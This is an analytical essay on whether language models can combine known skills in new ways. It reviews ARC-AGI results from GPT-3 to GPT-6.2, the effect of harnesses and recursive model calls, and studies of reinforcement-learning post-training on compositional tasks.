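In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit on AI development. One problem with relying on loss is that finished models with the same loss are not equally capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters are public, gain capability at a fixed perplexity about half as fast as the best such models improve overall.

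None of these figures isolates new combinations. A developer could isolate them by measuring loss only on tokens that depend on a combination absent from the training data but made of common parts. A steady fall in that loss with scale would be much better evidence for scale than a fall in average loss.

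## What do later training, written reasoning and tools add?

The leading models of 2026 can combine known parts in new ways. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that by July GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Such a proof combines known definitions and theorems in a new way, so it's hard to argue that systems built on neural networks can't recombine what they know.

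It is much harder to tell how much of this ability comes from pre-training, because leading models also go through extensive reinforcement learning, write long reasoning before they answer, and use tools such as code and proof checkers. Researchers could separate these contributions by giving a finished model and its base model the same problems, with the same tools and time, but companies rarely publish the base versions of their best models. Comparing an older model with a newer one, as with the compositionality gaps of GPT-4o and o4-mini, can't separate them because the models differ in several ways at once.

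Failures are easier to attribute than successes. If a model fails even with later training, written reasoning and tools, pre-training alone was presumably not enough either. The exception is when later training damages an ability the base model had, as fine-tuning on a few hundred examples may have done to the largest T5 models.

### ARC-AGI from GPT-3 to GPT-6.2

Scores on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, went from zero to nearly perfect while models were changing in all these ways. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every puzzle follows a different rule, but the rules use only concepts that children typically have before age four, such as objects, basic topology and simple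 arithmetic. The solver therefore has to combine familiar concepts in new ways and, unlike in SCAN, discover which combination it needs.

Four years of larger models raised ARC-AGI scores only slightly. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o scored 5%, although programs that simply tried out combinations of operations had reached up to 50% years earlier. The large gains came with reasoning models. The table includes figures from a later ARC Prize analysis.

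| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | Average tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0 | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | 5 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 14 | 11,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8 | 6,000 |
| o1, low to high effort | 20.5 to 35 | 7,000 to 22,000 |
| o3-preview, less compute | 75.7 | 335,000 |
| o3-preview, more compute | 87.5 | 57 million |

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on examples of written reasoning. R1-Zero scored nearly as well as R1, which was trained on such examples, so the examples can't explain much of R1's lead over GPT-4o. The remaining possible causes are the reinforcement learning, the written reasoning and the different base model.

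François Chollet, who devised the puzzles, argues that ordinary language models store millions of small programs and retrieve whichever one fits the prompt. In his view, they have more than enough knowledge but can't combine these programs into a new one when a task requires it. Based on o3-preview's result, he suggested that o3 can combine them, because it searches through many possible chains of thought, and that training a bigger GPT-4 on more data would never have achieved the same result.

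He acknowledged that he was speculating about how o3 works. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training. o3-preview made 6 attempts at each puzzle in the cheaper setting and 1,024 in the more expensive one. The result shows that systems built around a language model can score higher than GPT-4o did, but it doesn't show which of the changes mattered.

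The second version of ARC-AGI has the same format but harder puzzles. In the 2025 competition, the best entry solved 24%, according to ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. The third version consists of small games with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to work them out by exploring. When it appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to the news site The Decoder. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed the following scores, in percent.

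| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |

The last two models did well on the grids but not on the games. This may be because developers have trained their models for the grid format. The Decoder reports that they now tune their systems to ARC's particular logic. Another possible reason is the harness, the program that runs a model, decides what text it receives at each step and carries out its actions.

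The harness can have a very large effect. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on these games despite its success in mathematics, and traced much of the problem to two settings, one that lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next and one that condenses long histories. With both switched on, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

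ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. With the standard one, which passes on only the notes the model saves, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7%. With one that preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, it scored up to 99.9%. In the second harness, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting also needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so the lower score alone would have understated the abilities it gained from training.

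With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% in the one that let it keep its history, so it hardly needed the extra reasoning when it had that history. This is still not evidence about pre-training alone, because switching off reasoning doesn't undo the reinforcement learning.

### Why a program can generalize where a single call does not

Besides preserving a model's memory, a harness can break a new problem into familiar pieces. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied this in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, using the Recursive Language Model, a harness that keeps a long input in a file instead of showing it all to the model. The model writes code to examine the file, and the code can call the model again on small parts of it.

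Suppose a file contains 1,000 questions, and the task is to count those that ask about a place. In a single call, the model has to read them all and keep count. With the harness, it can write a program that splits the file into batches of 20, calls the model to label each batch, and adds up the labels. If the file grows to 10,000 questions, the program makes ten times as many calls, each still with 20 questions, whereas a single call would give the model an input unlike any it has trained on. Zhang and colleagues describe such a task as locally in-distribution, meaning that every call gives the model a familiar kind of input even though the whole task is new.

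Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. On its own, the model often did better on the short tasks than it did with a recursive harness, which could run code and call the model again, but it improved less on the long ones. With the recursive harness, scores on the long tasks closely followed those on the short ones, and training also carried over to different subject matter, for instance from sorting questions by type to questions about spam. A simpler harness that could run code but not call the model again did well on tasks that code can solve, such as following links through a network, but had more trouble when each piece of text needed a judgment.

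Zhang and colleagues use the term "in-distribution" loosely. They can't check whether a model's training data contained inputs like these, so they count an input as familiar if the model handles it reliably. This makes their explanation partly circular, but it has some independent support because the programs that solved long tasks closely resembled programs that had succeeded in training.

On eight harder benchmarks, the harness did not always help. The table shows average scores.

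| Setup | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive harness | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning on purpose-built tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| The same, after fine-tuning on worked examples | Not tested | 58.5 |

The weaker model did worse with the harness than without it. The stronger one gained nearly 16 points, but more than half of that gain came from a single benchmark with about 456 million tokens, far too many for the model to read in one call. Training on the short tasks added only 2.4 points to the stronger model's average and slightly lowered its scores on three of the eight benchmarks.

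The best result came from training Qwen3.8-27B on a strategy supplied by another model, Claude Opus 5.5. Claude analyzed separate examples of each benchmark, proposed a program for solving them, and built artificial tasks that the same kind of program could solve. Qwen was then trained on worked solutions that followed the proposed programs. As with the hand-written decomposition prompts of 2022, it is unclear how much of the planning Qwen could have done without help.

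Zhang and colleagues also chained four tasks, so that the model had to solve each one to unlock the next. They chose tasks that the fine-tuned model solved 97.5% of the time individually. At that rate, it would have completed about 90% of the chains (0.975^4), even without the second attempt it had at each task, but it completed only 55.2%. A hint to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness lowered this to 47.2%, while training on examples of doing so raised it to 77.5%. The same training did not help the original Qwen3.8-27B, which could not reliably solve the individual tasks and completed only 9.9% of the chains.

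### Does practice on single skills teach a model to combine them?

The experiments with harnesses mix the effects of the program with those of training. He, Li and colleagues focused on training in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026), comparing models that practiced operations separately with models that practiced them in sequences.

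The tasks use data structures, which are standard ways for programs to organize information. The simplest is a list. In a single-operation problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a combined problem, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The model could write out its reasoning, and it got a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise. He and colleagues trained each version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for the same number of steps on problems of length 5 to 10, then tested it on lengths of up to 30.

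Training on single operations made the model better at those operations, but only slightly better at long runs of insertions and little or no better at sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved its performance on both kinds of problem. He and colleagues found the same pattern on the mixed sequences in models from the Llama and OLMo families.

Training on sequences gives the model more practice, since each sequence contains several operations, but results on a harder task show that this can't fully explain the benefit. The model had to split a list of numbers repeatedly into halves, compute a summary of each part, and merge the summaries. All versions of the model were nearly perfect at the separate operations, but the one that had practiced only those soon fell to almost zero on the whole task as the lists got longer. The version trained on whole tasks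 did much better, though it also got sharply worse with length.

He and colleagues explain this with a bound on how often a model fails. If ε is its error rate on single operations in practice, then

`chance of failing the combined task ≤ C × ε`

The factor C compares how often each situation comes up over the whole combined task with how often it came up in practice. For a task of T steps, C is at least T. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, the chance of failure is at most 20% if practice matched the task perfectly. If one kind of input instead accounts for 10% of the steps in the combined task but only 1% of the practice problems, C is at least 20 × 0.10 / 0.01, or 200. The bound is then above 100%, so being good at single operations no longer guarantees any success on the combined task. The model may still handle the rare inputs, because the bound describes the worst case. The guarantee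 is stronger in the other direction, because a mistake at the first step usually ruins the final answer. A model that does well on sequences must therefore be good at first steps, which are single operations.

The model trained on sequences also did better than the original on trees and networks with different shapes from those in training. Its practice at combining skills helped only modestly on tasks that needed a skill it had not practiced. One such task was to organize points in two dimensions, which requires dividing a set of points along one dimension. Another described a familiar problem as a story about patients booking appointments, so the model first had to work out the underlying problem. Training directly on the two-dimensional tasks improved performance on them far more.

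*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (June, Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry with better control over what the model had seen. It used 24 functions that transform text strings and 10 patterns for passing results between them. In `f7(f11(x), f3(x))`, for example, functions 11 and 3 work on the same string and function 7 receives both results. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions to three-step problems, then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on four-step combinations that were absent from both stages.

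| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8 |
| Plus reinforcement learning on single functions and patterns | 14.8 |
| Plus reinforcement learning on three-step problems | 42.6 |

Reinforcement learning helped most with new combinations. In another of their experiments, it raised accuracy from 83% to 98% on familiar three-step combinations and from 22% to 55% on unfamiliar ones. The remaining 43-point gap is large for a model that had practiced every function involved. Reinforcement learning worked best when its problems did not overlap with those used for fine-tuning, perhaps because the model could not succeed by repeating solutions it had learned.

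### Bringing out an ability or building one

These results could mean that pre-training already builds the ability to recombine and later training brings it out, or that later training creates the ability from parts that pre-training supplied.

The best argument for the first account is that reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally. Kong and colleagues make this precise. Suppose a useful step appears in a share p of the model's attempts, attempts with the step succeed more often than attempts without it by an amount Δ, and the overall success rate is s. Among successful attempts, the step's share is higher by

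`p × (1 − p) × Δ / s`

If the step appears in 10% of attempts, and attempts succeed 50% of the time with it and 10% of the time without it, then the overall success rate s is 14%. The step appears in about 36% of successful attempts, 26 percentage points more than in all attempts, so training on the successful ones makes it more common. If p is zero, training has no examples of the step to reward. Fu and Liu's result for SCAN's length split also fits this explanation, because reinforcement learning mostly made the model give correct answers that it could already produce in one of ten tries.

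Supporters of the second account can point out that practice on single operations failed in both studies. If later training only taught a model to work carefully or present its answers properly, that practice should have helped almost as much as practice on sequences. Supporters of the first account can reply that practice on sequences rewards a weak ability to combine operations, while practice on single operations never uses that ability.

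Repeated sampling could help settle this. An accuracy of 4.8% might mean that the model solves every problem about one time in twenty, or that it always solves one problem in twenty and never the rest. With 100 attempts per problem, the first model would solve about 99% of the problems at least once, while the second would still solve 5%. Only the first has a general ability that training could bring out. The answers must be long enough to rule out lucky guesses, and the test should start from a base model. The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by He and colleagues started from models that had already gone through instruction tuning, and Kong and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only after fine-tuning.

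A more expensive experiment would pre-train several models on texts that differ only in how many combinations they contain, then give them all the same later training. If the models ended up equally good at new combinations, we could attribute that ability to the later training. Kong and colleagues ran a similar test one stage later, leaving four functions out of the fine-tuning data but including them in the reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy on unfamiliar three-step problems from 15 to 36%, compared with an increase from 22 to 55% when fine-tuning had covered every function. It therefore did not make up for the functions missing from fine-tuning.

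It is also unclear whether the improvement extends to skills that later training doesn't cover. When Kong and colleagues removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning problems, the model did worse on combinations containing them, even though it had seen those functions in fine-tuning. Practicing the eight functions alone did not carry over well to longer combinations, but practicing them in combinations largely fixed the problem. These results are hard to reconcile with the simple form of either account, because a general ability should have extended to the eight functions whether reinforcement learning created it or brought it out. But 24 string functions are a tiny range of practice compared with what commercial models get, and a model that has learned to combine thousands of different skills may be better at combining ones it has not practiced.
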